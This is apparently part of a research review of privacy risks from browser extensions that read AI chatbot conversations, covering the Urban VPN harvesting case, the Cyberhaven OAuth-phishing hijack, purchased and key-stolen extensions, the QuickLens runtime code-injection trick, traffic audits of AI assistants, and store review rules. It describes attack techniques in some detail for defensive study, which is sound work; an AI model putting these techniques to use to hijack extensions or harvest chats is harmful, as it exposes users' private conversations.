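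Koi's report on Urban VPN has less independent confirmation than the amount of press coverage suggests. The report gives a total of ten platforms but lists only eight, and Tom's Guide's *This VPN is harvesting your AI conversations* repeats the same total and list. Tom's Guide did read the privacy policy and store declarations itself, which supports the account of what the publisher disclosed, but not of what the code did.

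In *Security Report*, Sharma (2026) told a Google forum for extension developers in February 2026 that Microsoft's Windows Defender had flagged Urban VPN Proxy as a "ChatGPTStealer". Another member pointed out that the extension identifier in the post didn't match the real one. The mismatch may just be a copying mistake, but it leaves the post too uncertain to count for much as independent evidence of misuse.

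Install counts are a poor measure of how many people had their conversations collected. They include people who never use a chatbot, and they may count people twice if they have the extension in two browsers. For the sidebars, they also include anyone who refused the consent request. But a count taken in December leaves out people who used Urban VPN in July and removed it in the fall. The true number could be well below 8 million, and there is no good way to estimate it from the store figures.

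Researchers mostly don't know what happened to the conversations afterwards, because they can't see inside the servers that received them. OX Security lists corporate espionage, identity theft and phishing as possible uses. Cyber Security News infers from the range of details sent with each PromptSnatcher capture that the operator meant to resell the data or build profiles of AI users. None of these reports traces a conversation to a buyer or identifies anyone the collection harmed. This is only weak evidence that no harm occurred, because someone who received a targeted phishing email would be unlikely to connect it to an ad blocker.

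### The Avast case and legal action since

Regulators can demand records that outside researchers never see. The best precedent is the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Avast, an antivirus company that offered to protect people from online tracking. According to TechRadar's *FTC bans Avast from selling user data to ad agencies*, the agency found that Avast had collected browsing data through its antivirus software and browser extensions since at least 2014. The FTC alleged that Avast sold this data to more than 100 third parties through its subsidiary Jumpshot. The data covered web browsing, not chats, but Avast, like Urban VPN, sold information obtained through a product meant to protect privacy.

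Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. It must get express consent before selling browsing data from other companies' products for that purpose. It also had to delete the data it had transferred to Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms derived from that data, and notify the people whose data it had sold without consent.

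Refunds began almost six years after Mozilla removed four of Avast's extensions in December 2019. The sales ended in 2020, but the settlement became final only on June 26, 2024, according to the law firm Hunton. The first refunds went out on December 2, 2025, when the agency sent $15.3 million to 103,152 customers, according to PPC Land, or about $148 each.

There appears to be no comparable public case against Urban VPN or BiScience. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) covers the nearest recent lawsuit, a proposed class action from March 2026. The suit alleges that trackers on the website of Perplexity, a chatbot company, gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations. If the case succeeds, it could help establish what a company owes people when it passes their chats to others. In a suit against an extension publisher, the court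 would also have to decide whether a vague consent prompt or a clause about continued use counts as permission.

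## Can an honest publisher's monitor be taken over?

An attacker can take over an honest publisher's monitor. In December 2024, one took over a Chrome extension from the security company Cyberhaven that helps employers stop sensitive data from leaking. The extension is a workplace monitor, like Nightfall's, and doesn't check a chatbot's replies. But the attack exploited the way publishers release extensions, so it could work just as well against a university's AI monitor.

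### How the attacker got in

The attack began with an email to the support address that Cyberhaven had published for its extension. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025), the email warned that Google might remove the extension from the Chrome Web Store for violating its policies, and included a link to accept those policies. The security company Sekoia studied similar emails to other developers. Their subject lines named the developer's extension and their sender addresses looked official, as heise's *Login data and chatGPT keys targeted* reports.

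The link led a Cyberhaven employee to a genuine Google page for OAuth, a system that lets people give an outside app some control over their account without sharing their password. The employee gave an app called "Privacy Policy Extension" permission to edit and publish the account's extensions.

In its preliminary analysis, Cyberhaven (2024) notes that the employee used two-factor login and Google's Advanced Protection, a stricter setting for people at high risk of attack. Neither stopped the attacker, and the employee saw no two-factor prompt. Two-factor login is designed to keep out someone who has stolen a password, but here the account holder gave the permission, so the attacker never needed the password. Checking the page's address, common advice against phishing, wouldn't have helped either, because the page belonged to Google.

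The attacker then added malicious code to a copy of the clean extension and uploaded it as version 24.10.4. The store approved it, and Chrome delivered it to existing users as an automatic update. *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* (Ting, 2024) gives the company's timeline. The code was active for 25 hours and 18 minutes, from 1:32 UTC on December 25 to 2:50 UTC on December 26. Cyberhaven's security team noticed it after about 22 hours, and the company notified affected customers about ten hours later.

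Ting, then Cyberhaven's chief executive, also writes that the team removed the malicious package within 60 minutes of detecting it. That would be 0:54 UTC at the latest, almost two hours before the code stopped being active. The team probably removed the package from the store, while browsers that already had it kept running it until they received the clean version, 24.10.5.

LayerX (2024), another security company, reported that the extension had over 400,000 users and presumed that the breach affected all of them. This is probably an overestimate, because only browsers that updated during those 25 hours received the code, and Cyberhaven says it reached "a portion" of its customers.

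### What the attacker took

The altered service worker downloaded a configuration file from the attacker's server that listed the websites to target. A new content script collected data when the user visited one of them. On the machines Cyberhaven examined, the targets were all Facebook addresses. The code took the user's Facebook access token, user ID, cookies, and details of personal, business and advertising accounts. It also watched for clicks on Facebook pages and looked for QR codes, probably to help the attacker get past Facebook's login checks.

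Nothing in Cyberhaven's reports shows that the attacker took chatbot conversations or the workplace data the extension was meant to protect. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the attacker took neither, since the attacker could have sent different configuration files to different machines.

At least one machine received a different file. Cyberhaven's *Update* (2025) reports that ".0002%" of affected machines had a configuration file containing ChatGPT addresses. That percentage is hard to believe, because 0.0002% of 400,000 is less than one machine. If Cyberhaven meant the fraction 0.0002, the file could have reached up to 80 machines. The company and its outside investigators concluded that the malicious code couldn't send data while using this file. Their working theory was that the file had come from another hijacked extension in the same campaign.

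Other extensions in the campaign seem to have targeted ChatGPT. DomainTools found a list of ChatGPT addresses on a server whose name imitated a VPN product, and heise reproduces a nearly identical list for the hijacked extension GraphQL Network Inspector. Sekoia's analysts assume that the attackers wanted login details and keys for OpenAI's models. Neither account shows that anyone copied conversations, though someone with a working login could presumably open the victim's chat history.

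Because the target list came from the attacker's server, the attacker could have used the same access to target chatbot pages. The ChatGPT file shows one limit on this inference. The malicious code mostly collected Facebook data, so taking conversations would probably have required different code and another update. If an AI monitor already relays text, the attacker might only have to change the address it sends the text to.

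### Cyberhaven's later findings

Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton analyzed the malicious version and confirmed the preliminary findings. Cyberhaven hired the firm, so the confirmation isn't fully independent, but Cyberhaven offered the firm's reports for download.

The preliminary analysis is more reliable than the chief executive's statement from the same day. Ting writes that the phishing attack compromised the employee's "credentials", but according to the analysis, it did not. The difference matters because a publisher that thinks it has lost a password may change it and leave the malicious app connected. Ting also says that the attacker was after logins to AI platforms, a claim the preliminary analysis doesn't support. The ChatGPT file, which Cyberhaven disclosed four days after its final report, may explain that claim.

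Cyberhaven employees can no longer connect outside apps to their accounts without approval from the security team, and that team now receives the store's emails about new versions. The company also removed its developers' permanent access to the store account. A research group could copy the first two changes with little effort if its university lets it control which apps its members connect. Cyberhaven also planned to host the extension on its own servers, because it found that the store offered "very few controls". Self-hosting is harder for a monitor that ordinary people install from the store.

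### How many extensions the campaign reached

The first widely reported count, given in Security Affairs' *Hacking campaign compromised at least 16 Chrome browser extensions*, was at least 16 extensions with more than 600,000 users. By January 2, 2025, the count had risen to 36 extensions and about 2.6 million users, according to a UAE Cyber Security Council notice published by ADGM (2025). Booz Allen Hamilton similarly counted more than 30 extensions besides Cyberhaven's and more than 2.6 million users.

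The count rose mainly because researchers kept finding extensions that contacted related servers or contained similar code, but also because they looked further back. SecurityWeek's *Cyberhaven Chrome Extension Hack Linked to Widening Supply Chain Campaign* reports that John Tuckner, the founder of Secure Annex, counted 29 extensions, of which attackers had compromised 16 in December 2024, ten earlier that year and three in 2023.

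Some of the larger counts may include extensions that nobody hijacked. Tuckner and Wladimir Palant, a founder of Adblock Plus, later found that the developers of some listed extensions had added the data-gathering code themselves, in a package they were paid to include. The user totals are also upper limits, because not every user received a malicious version.

Several of the hijacked extensions were AI tools. *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2024) lists "Bard AI chat" and "AI Assistant - ChatGPT and Gemini for Chrome" among them. These are chat assistants, not monitors, but people type the same kinds of private things into them as into the chats a monitor reads.

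### Buying the extension

An attacker with some money can buy an extension instead of tricking its publisher. The Great Suspender, a free Chrome extension that saved memory by pausing unused tabs, had about two million users when its creator, Dean Oemcke, sold it in June 2020. According to McConnell's *Malware in open-source web extensions* (2021), the announcement mentioned a purchase but didn't identify the new owner.

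The new owner released an update in October 2020 that downloaded and ran a script from an outside server. The script was disguised as Open Web Analytics, a legitimate tool for measuring web traffic. By then the extension could inspect and change users' web requests, so investigators feared that the script was stealing logins. They never confirmed this, because the server returned a harmless version to anyone who requested the script directly.

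The extension's public code offered limited protection because the version in the store didn't match the code on GitHub, and only about a dozen people were following the problem. McConnell noticed the update only because The Great Suspender, unlike most extensions, announced its updates. AI monitors that publish their code have the same weakness, since users usually can't tell whether the store's version matches the code that volunteers have checked.

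Microsoft's Edge browser was flagging the extension as malware by November 2020, according to CNCF TAG Security's *The Great Suspender* (2021). The owner then released a version without the suspicious code, but most existing users never received it, apparently because the malicious version had turned off automatic updates. Google disabled the extension on February 4, 2021, about four months after the malicious release.

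Cyberhaven ended its incident in about a day, partly because it was still an honest publisher and could send its users a clean version. After a sale, the new owner is the publisher, so if that owner adds malicious code, users have to rely on the store or outside researchers to notice.

Developers have good financial reasons to sell. Updating a popular free extension and answering its users is time-consuming and usually unpaid. *Is Your Browser Extension a Botnet Backdoor?* (Krebs, 2021) describes Infatica, a company that paid developers $15 to $45 a month per 1,000 active users to include its code, which routed other people's web traffic through users' browsers. A developer with 50,000 users, the minimum Infatica looked for, could earn $750 to $2,250 a month while keeping the extension.

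Small extensions can be very cheap. As a demonstration, Tuckner bought one called Website Blocker for $50 and paid a $5 fee to transfer it to himself, CyberScoop reports. He said it was "absolutely impossible" for users to know when an extension changes owners.

### Stolen keys and compromised components

Publishers can also release updates automatically, using a secret key that lets their software upload a new version to the store. Anyone who steals the key can do the same. On December 24, 2025, an attacker used a leaked key to publish version 2.68 of Trust Wallet's extension, which stores cryptocurrency. The update passed the store's review and was released without going through the company's own. It collected the secrets that control users' wallets. Trust Wallet counted 2,520 drained wallets and losses of about $8.5 million, and promised to reimburse the victims.

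Trust Wallet believes it lost the key through a compromised software component. Developers build extensions partly from free packages that other people wrote, many of which come from a public collection called npm. In November 2025, attackers hid malicious code in many legitimate npm packages, in a campaign known as Sha1-Hulud or Shai-Hulud 2.0. When a developer installed one of these packages, the code searched their computer for passwords and keys, according to the security company BlockSec. Trust Wallet says the campaign exposed both its store key and the extension's source code. It has "high confidence" that the campaign and its own incident are "likely related".

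In that case the component attacked the developers and did not need to reach users. A component can also deliver harmful code to users if the developer builds it into the extension. The paid data-gathering package that Tuckner and Palant found reached users this way, although the developers had chosen to include it.

Cyberhaven made a repeat of its incident less likely by taking away its developers' access to the store. But it still publishes with a key, so it has to protect that key from the kind of theft Trust Wallet suffered. A small team that builds a monitor from dozens of npm packages faces the same risk, probably with fewer people watching for it.

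### Takeovers in 2026

The best-documented takeover of 2026 involved QuickLens, an extension with about 7,000 users that searched the screen with Google Lens. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the developer offered the extension for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. The owner's address on the store page changed on February 1, 2026, and a malicious update followed on February 17.

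QuickLens kept working, but the new version contacted the attacker's server every five minutes to fetch code. It stored that code in the browser, then added an invisible image to every page the user opened, with an instruction to run the code when the image loaded. It also removed security headers, the rules that websites send to the browser to block this kind of interference.

McConnell had expected Manifest V3's ban on downloaded code to make attacks like the one on The Great Suspender much easier to catch. But QuickLens broke the ban in a way that was hard to see. According to Tuckner, its package showed only a function that creates images, and the malicious code existed only while the extension was running.

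The update also asked for broader permissions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*, which may have given some users a warning. Someone who took over an AI monitor to read chats wouldn't need to ask for more permissions, because the monitor can already read them.

The same developer had created ShotBird, a screenshot tool with 800 users that changed owners at about the same time. Its new version used a fake Chrome update to trick people into installing malware that recorded what they typed into web forms and stole their saved passwords. Researchers think the same attacker controlled both extensions. The Hacker News gives no evidence that the original developer knew what the buyer intended.

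ShotBird's original developer claimed that it did all its processing on the user's device, but a new owner doesn't have to keep such a promise. A monitor that analyzes chats locally is safer while its publisher remains honest, because it has no relay that could leak them, but a single update could add one.

Other cases from 2026 were larger, but fewer details about them are public. TechSpot reported in March that the new owners of Save Image as Type, with over 1 million users, had added code that diverted the commissions online shops pay for referrals. In August, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) described a campaign that stole cryptocurrency and login details. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) reported that the attackers had built 14 of the 19 extensions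 and bought the other five from legitimate developers. The extensions did what they advertised until the attackers added the malicious code.

### Research-built monitors

There appear to be no public reports of anyone taking over a research-built AI monitor. An attacker who wants advertising accounts or cryptocurrency would gain more from a popular extension, and Infatica wouldn't have wanted one with as few users as Safety Nudges.

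Having few users only partly protects a monitor from takeover. ShotBird's 800 users were enough to attract a buyer, and the phishing campaign that caught Cyberhaven doesn't seem to have chosen its targets carefully. Conversations about health, work or relationships may also be worth more per person than the data a screenshot tool can reach, particularly if the attacker knows who the users are.

Unlike most companies, research projects also tend to lose their maintainers when funding ends and students graduate. The extension can remain in volunteers' browsers for years afterward, with permission to read their chats. During that time, someone still has to protect the store account and refuse any offer to buy the extension. If an attacker did get in, a research team with a few dozen users and no security staff might take much longer to notice than the 22 hours Cyberhaven took.

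## How much access do AI extensions ask for, and what do they send out?

Many AI extensions can read every website their users visit, and several popular ones send out kinds of data that their publishers don't declare. An extension's permissions limit what it can read. The publisher itself reports what the extension collects, in the store's privacy labels and the privacy policy. Finding out what the extension actually sends requires recording its network traffic.

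The permissions an extension requests, the data collection its publisher declares, and the data it sends can differ widely, so a figure for one is not a reliable measure of another. An extension with permission to read every website may send nothing, and one whose publisher declares no data collection may send the address of every page the user asks about.

### Permissions and declarations

In January 2026, Incogni, which sells a personal data removal service, published a study of 442 AI-powered Chrome extensions. It found that 52% collected some user data, according to Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions*. The technology site tbreak reports that the most common type of data collected was website content, at 31.4% of extensions, followed by personally identifiable information, such as names, at 29.2%. The extensions had about 115.5 million downloads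 between them.

The data collection figures come from publishers' own declarations, so the true share could well be higher. Incogni also has a commercial interest in people worrying about their personal data, though anyone could check its percentages against the store's labels.

The percentages were higher a year earlier. Incogni's *Ranking AI-Powered Chrome Extensions by Privacy Risk in 2025* covered 238 extensions, of which 67% declared collecting data and 41% declared collecting personally identifiable information. The drop is weak evidence that AI extensions became more private, because the sample nearly doubled between the two editions, and the added extensions may collect less or have publishers who declare less.

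Incogni gives extensions two risk ratings. "Risk impact" estimates how much damage an extension could do if someone turned it against its users, and depends on the permissions it requires. "Risk likelihood" estimates how probable it is that the extension will turn malicious, based on factors such as the publisher's reputation and how long the extension has been in the store. In the 2026 study, Grammarly and QuillBot ranked as potentially the most privacy-damaging of the extensions with millions of downloads, but both had a low risk likelihood. They ranked high because they have broad access and many users, so the ranking is not evidence of misuse.

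Incogni advises users to focus more on impact than on likelihood, because an extension can turn harmful without its publisher intending it. The Cyberhaven takeover supports this advice, because the company's good reputation did not limit what the attacker could read.

The 2025 edition also ranks extensions by a privacy score, where higher is worse. The formula is 2 × (types of data collected) + 2 × (sensitive permissions) + (other permissions). This score works badly for AI monitors because it ignores how much of each type of data an extension takes. Suppose a monitor's publisher declares that it collects only website content, and the monitor needs one sensitive permission and one other permission. The monitor would score 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, better than the average writing assistant's 7.4, even if it relayed every word of every chat.

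The formula also treats all sensitive permissions alike. Of the 238 extensions in the 2025 edition, 93 required the temporary activeTab permission and 67 required access to all websites. Each adds two points, although access to all websites should worry a user much more.

Incogni's researchers say they didn't test most of the extensions in that edition, so those publishers' claims to collect nothing went unchecked. Help Net Security says nobody can verify such claims without the source code, although recording an extension's traffic can show that a claim is false.

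An extension that accurately declares its data practices can still be unsafe. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, describes 82 Chrome extensions that LayerX found collecting and selling personal data. They had more than 6.5 million users, and their publishers disclosed the data sharing in their privacy policies. The extensions were not AI monitors but general tools, including some for customizing profile pictures.

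### What popular AI assistants send

The best evidence on what AI extensions send comes from Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*. They audited ten browser assistants, which are extensions that answer questions about web pages, summarize them and add AI answers to search results. They chose the ten most popular that offered all three features, from Sider, with 4 million installs, to Copilot: AI Assistant, with 30,000. The conference version covers nine, and the list published by UC Davis, where several of the researchers work, leaves out Wiseone.

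The researchers routed a laptop's traffic through mitmproxy, a program that sits between the browser and the internet. They set Chrome to trust the program's security certificate so that mitmproxy could decrypt and record everything the browser sent. For each test, they started a fresh browser profile and installed one assistant.

The researchers then visited ten public websites, such as CNN and Wikipedia, and ten private ones, including a health portal, Gmail and Slack, where they logged in to their own accounts. On each site they asked each of the ten assistants to summarize the page and answer a question about it, for a total of 200 tests.

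Nine of the ten assistants sent requests to their publisher's server, which then called a language model. The other, ChatGPT for Google, sent them directly to ChatGPT through the user's own account. Along with the question, the assistants often sent the page's content, sometimes including medical records, grades and private messages. Merlin also recorded what the user typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a US tax refund page.

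The store's privacy labels were a poor guide to this. Only Sider, HARPA AI and Wiseone listed website content among the data they collected. The table compares the labels with some of the researchers' observations.

| Assistant | Data types declared in the store | What the audit observed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | Sent questions and page addresses to its own server |
| Copilot: AI Assistant | Personal details | Sent the full chat history with every new question |
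| Merlin | Personal details, location | Sent page content, form entries and chat history to its own server, and questions to Google Analytics |
| MaxAI | Personal details, user activity | Sent chat history to its own server and page addresses to Mixpanel |
| HARPA AI | Personal details, user activity, web history, website content | Collected the full page on all 20 sites and sent page addresses to Mixpanel |

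HARPA's publisher contradicted itself in its store listing. It wrote "we do not collect or sell userdata" in the description but listed four types of collected data in the label.

Perplexity is more private than its row suggests. Vekaria and colleagues judged it the most private of the ten assistants, despite its inaccurate label. To summarize a page, it sent only the address to Perplexity's server, which fetched the page itself. The server couldn't log in as the user, so it never saw private pages. An AI monitor could copy this approach only if the user supplied a share link, because chats are usually behind a login too.

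Some data went to companies that had no part in answering users' questions. Merlin sent the questions to Google Analytics, which measures how people use websites and apps. Sider, Merlin and TinaMind also sent identifiers for the user and the chat to Google's analytics services. HARPA and MaxAI sent page addresses to Mixpanel, another analytics company. The same could happen with chat monitors, because a developer can add an analytics tool to any extension in a few minutes, perhaps without checking everything it collects.

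The audit found that none of the ten assistants passively tracked clicks, scrolling or page visits unrelated to their own features, although their permissions would have let them. Five responded only when the user asked for help. Two, Sider and Copilot: AI Assistant, responded automatically to web searches, and the other three responded sometimes automatically and sometimes on request.

The researchers also tested whether the assistants built profiles of users. They posed as a rich man from Southern California, born in the 1980s, who likes horses, and revealed these facts through searches, web pages or summaries. They then asked questions such as "Am I rich?" After the search test, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot: AI Assistant, Monica and Sider got all five facts right. They also suggested horse-related vacation activities in a new tab.

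This part of the evidence is less convincing than the traffic recordings. In the control test, Monica and Sider also answered that the user was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports, although nobody had told them this. Some of their correct answers may therefore have been guesses, or the questions may have revealed the facts.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, generally binds health providers, insurers and their contractors, and doesn't cover an extension that a patient chose to install. Vekaria and colleagues therefore also go too far when they say that collecting medical records clearly violated HIPAA. In a way, this makes the finding more worrying, because a patient's records may lose that legal protection once an extension has copied them.

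The recordings end at the first server. They can't show how long a publisher kept the data or who else received it from there.

### How many AI extensions are malicious

The audit covered popular assistants, so it can't show how often extensions are built to deceive. Seetharam and colleagues searched for deceptive extensions among 5,551 selected by AI-related keywords and found 154 new malicious ones, or 2.8%. They checked each extension's store listing, code, behavior and contacts with outside servers for warning signs, then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand.

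Many of the 154 weren't really AI tools, and many probably didn't steal text, so the 2.8% figure isn't the share of AI tools that steal conversations.

Seetharam and colleagues highlight 29 malicious extensions with an AI theme, but they are inconsistent about who found them. In one place they count the 29 among their own 154 discoveries, and elsewhere among a larger set of 341, which adds 187 extensions that other people had already reported. Their list of AI-themed cases fits the larger set better, because they credit 18 of the list's 30 entries to earlier reports and only 12 (about 0.2% of 5,551) to their own work.

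Much of the rest was probably advertising fraud. The researchers describe one campaign of at least 68 extensions, including a fake photo editor that pushed users to download a browser so that its operator could earn a commission. Another had 75, including a Pokémon mouse cursor that led users to unwanted software. They don't say how many of these extensions were among the 154, but the two campaigns could account for most of the 154.

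The 0.2% figure probably underestimates the share of AI-themed extensions that are malicious, because it excludes those the researchers missed and those others had already reported. It still suggests that outright malice is much rarer than undeclared data collection, which the Vekaria audit found in several of ten mainstream products.

Permission to read websites is an incomplete guide to an extension's risk. One of the 12, Perplexity Search, imitated the real Perplexity extension and changed the browser's search settings so that prompts typed into the address bar went to the attacker's server. The server then forwarded the user to the real Perplexity for an answer. The attacker could collect prompts this way without reading any web page.

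Seetharam and colleagues list TinaMind version 2.13.0 as malicious, based on an earlier public report. Vekaria and colleagues tested version 2.14.2 and found it one of the less intrusive assistants, but the results of a traffic audit apply only to the version tested.

### What chatbot sites already share

The exposure chatbot users already have is a useful baseline for anyone weighing the risks of installing a monitor. Chatbot sites use many of the same advertising and analytics tools as other websites, and two 2026 measurement studies examined what those tools receive.

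*Tracking Conversations* tested 20 popular chatbots. The researchers made new accounts, submitted the prompt "pregnancy test near me" to each and searched the recorded traffic for the prompt, the chat's title and link, and the user's name and email address. All except Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai shared some information with at least one outside company. Gemini sent data to Google Analytics, but the researchers didn't count this as outside sharing because Google owns both.

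Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn were the three chatbots that sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity. Each company's privacy policy named some outside recipients but not Clarity.

Seven of the chatbots had a private or temporary mode, which protected users much better. In that mode, the researchers found no outside company receiving the conversation or the user's identity.

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, of which 25 were general and 17 specialized in education, health or law. The researchers submitted more than one prompt and moved between chats, because trackers often send data when the user does something new. For the chatbots that leaked text, they also used a modified browser that recorded which script had read the text and from where.

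Researchers found that 21 of the 42 chatbots sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' exact prompts. The 17 specialized chatbots were no safer. Eight sent titles and five sent prompts. In one of those prompts, the supposed user described anxiety and trouble sleeping.

Most of these leaks came from page titles. Many chatbots write a short summary of each conversation and use it as the title of the web page, and trackers routinely collect page titles. Titles reveal very little on most websites, but a chatbot's page title might be "Telling your employer about epilepsy". The researchers examined nine of the general chatbots more closely, and all nine sent a title to an outside company when the user opened an old chat.

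Trackers could often connect the title to a person. Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, sometimes in scrambled form. On eight of them, a single company received both the email address and the title or prompt.

Leaks were common in both studies, but the results differ for some sites. *Tracking Conversations* found three chatbots that sent readable text to Clarity, and none of them is among the four general chatbots that Bekos and colleagues found leaking exact prompts. The sites may have changed between the tests. The methods may also have differed, because the *Tracking Conversations* team unpacked compressed data before searching it, and Bekos and colleagues don't describe doing so. Each study may therefore have missed some leaks.

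Both studies used very few prompts. Bekos and colleagues also tested from only one place in the United States and accepted all tracking requests, so users who refuse tracking might have less exposure. The results also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT and Grok were leaking titles when Bekos and colleagues first tested them, but the trackers responsible had been removed by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

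### What a monitor adds

A monitor that relays conversations usually exposes far more text than these trackers do. A tracker that collects page titles gets a few words about each chat. In the earlier 20-turn example, the monitor's server and the judge model's provider would each receive all 6,000 words.

A relaying monitor adds the most exposure on the chatbots that leak least. Since ChatGPT removed those trackers, such a monitor could easily be the only outside party that receives the text of a ChatGPT user's conversations. Bekos and colleagues found that You.com sent each prompt to Google in an average of 92 separate requests. A monitor would add less exposure there, but it would still share the chatbot's replies and send data to more companies.

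A monitor can also undo some of the protection of a private chat. Private mode is a setting on the chatbot's own site, so it doesn't stop an extension from reading the page. Unless the monitor's developer has programmed it to skip private chats, it will probably relay them like any others. Users may well save their most sensitive questions for this mode.

Trackers are worse than monitors in one respect, because they often have the user's email address and can follow the same person across many websites. A monitor's server may have only an IP address and an access code to identify the user, though people frequently identify themselves in their chats.

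The two kinds of exposure can also combine. A monitor may contain trackers, as Merlin and MaxAI do. If it shows a warning inside the chat page, a session-replay tool there could record the warning along with the conversation. Neither study found session-replay tools sending readable text from ChatGPT or Claude, the two chatbots that Safety Nudges supports, so this recording is mainly a concern for monitors that work on other sites.

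### What is still unknown about AI monitors

None of these studies reports results for an extension built mainly to check a chatbot's replies. There are few such tools, and they have few users. Incogni's 2025 edition included only extensions with more than 1,000 users, which would have excluded Safety Nudges, which has 74. Vekaria and colleagues chose the most popular search assistants, and none of their 20 test sites was an AI chatbot.

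These results are hard to apply to monitors because monitors differ from assistants. Most of the assistants could work on any website, while a monitor may need access to only one or two, which should make it safer. But half of the assistants waited for the user to ask for something, whereas a monitor like Safety Nudges sends every turn automatically. A research group has less reason than a company to add advertising trackers, although it may use analytics to study how people respond to its warnings.

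There appears to be no published traffic audit of a research-built AI monitor, but one would be fairly easy to do. A researcher could install the monitor on a laptop running mitmproxy, type a distinctive sentence into a chatbot and see which servers received it. Repeating this over several turns would show whether the monitor resends the whole history, and repeating it in a private chat would show whether the monitor sends those chats too. The test would have to be repeated after each update, and it wouldn't show where the text went after the first server.

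## Does store review stop harmful extensions?

Store review stops many harmful extensions, but often slowly, and it can't determine what a monitor's publisher does with chats once they reach its server. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all check extensions before listing them in their stores and can act against them later. The most thorough outside study of these checks covers only Google's store, and its data end in March 2024.

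### Checks before publication

Every extension in the Chrome Web Store goes through automated checks, and some also need a manual review, according to Google's *Check on your review status*. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* lists the signals that may lead to a closer look: a new developer, a new extension, a request for dangerous permissions, or significant changes to the code. Most reviews take a few days, though some take weeks. Publishers may compress their code but may not obfuscate it (deliberately make it hard to read).

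Some of these signals work poorly for AI monitors. Google spends longer reviewing extensions that ask to read every website, because they could collect browsing histories or bank details. A ChatGPT monitor needs access to only one site. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes an attack extension that needs only clipboard access, a content script on the ChatGPT page and a connection to the attacker's server. The researchers point out that earlier malicious extensions used far more sensitive privileges. Because a monitor's permissions are narrow, it may get a lighter review.

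Microsoft's *Developer policies* for Edge require publishers to supply a test account if an extension needs a login, and to make sure any server it depends on is working, so that reviewers can try it. Microsoft (2025) also gives faster reviews to selected extensions with a good record. Microsoft (2026) announced in September that it had automated many of the repeatable checks because AI coding tools had led to a surge in submissions. It says its standards haven't changed and that reviewers now have more time for complex cases. The announcement has no figures on how many harmful extensions the checks catch.

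Firefox relies more on review after publication. According to Mozilla's *What does review rejection mean to users?*, software checks each extension at submission, and a person can review it at any time, "sometimes before publication". People once reviewed everything in the Firefox store before release, which could take months. Mozilla dropped that requirement after adopting a new extension system in 2017 that reduced the damage an extension could do.

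Mozilla has a stricter rule than Google for packages that contain compressed or machine-generated code. Its *Add-on Policies* require publishers to submit the original source code and instructions for rebuilding the package, while Google only suggests that publishers submit their code as they wrote it. If a person reviews a monitor for Firefox, they should therefore find it easier to work out what its code does.

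### Updates and publishers' accounts

Google requires a new review for each new version of a Chrome extension, according to its page *Update your Chrome Web Store item*, and Microsoft has the same rule for Edge. Google exempts updates that change only "safe static rules", which tell the browser how to handle certain web requests. These rules can't read a chat, so the exemption matters little for monitors.

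Harmful updates still get through, as they did at Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet. Seetharam and colleagues traced successive versions of an extension that imitated the DeepSeek chatbot. The first two were harmless, but a later one added the address of a malicious server. The publisher had also re-obfuscated the 8,000-line background script, so a comparison with the previous version would have shown changes almost everywhere. Since Google bans obfuscation, a strict reviewer could have rejected the update for that alone. A related extension imitating Manus, another AI product, stayed in the Chrome store for about three months in 2025.

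The stores also try to stop outsiders from publishing updates. Google's *Two step verification* requires publishers to use two-step login, and Google's *Best practices for extension developers* recommends a physical security key and the Advanced Protection Program. Two-step login and Advanced Protection didn't stop the Cyberhaven attacker.

A more useful defense has existed since May 2025. Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) explains that publishers can register a key with the store, which then rejects any update not signed with the matching private key. An attacker who had tricked an employee into connecting a malicious app could upload a new version but couldn't sign it. But the feature is optional, and it helps only if the publisher stores the private key separately from its other secrets. Malware that searches a developer's computer, as in the campaign Trust Wallet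 blames for its losses, might find both the key and the credentials needed to upload an update. The feature also doesn't protect users if the publisher sells the extension, because the seller can hand over the key.

### Rules about users' data

Google's main rule on what publishers do with data, its Limited Use policy, lets them use the data only to provide or improve the extension's single purpose. They may pass it to others only if that purpose requires it, or for a few other reasons such as obeying the law or preventing fraud. Google's *Limited Use* bans all sales and transfers to data brokers, even of anonymized or aggregated data, so removing names from chats doesn't make selling them acceptable.

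9to5Google (2020) reported the ban on brokers in November 2020, along with the declarations that publishers must make about selling data. On its face, the ban rules out the kind of arrangement that Urban VPN's privacy policy described five years later, so the failure was probably in enforcement rather than in the rule.

Limited Use lets a monitor send chats to a judge model if the monitor needs that model to produce its warnings. But the publisher's staff generally need the user's explicit consent to read specific data, with exceptions for security, legal duties and some internal uses of anonymized data. This restriction affects research monitors, whose developers may want to read transcripts to check whether the warnings were right.

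Google's August 2026 requirement to disclose all data collection closes a gap that particularly affected monitors. Previously, Google's *Program Policies* required prominent disclosure and consent before installation only for data not closely related to the extension's advertised function. Chats are closely related to what a monitor does, so its publisher could argue that the old requirement didn't apply. In the same update, Walton announced a ban on extensions designed to get around AI services' safety guardrails. The ban shouldn't affect a monitor that only reads replies and warns about them.

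Under an unusual Edge rule, a publisher needs written consent from people who don't use the extension before it can "publish" their personal information to an outside service. Read literally, this could cover a monitor that relays a chat about the user's sister, and no publisher could realistically comply. Microsoft may have meant something narrower, such as extensions that collect contact lists.

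### Data declarations in Firefox

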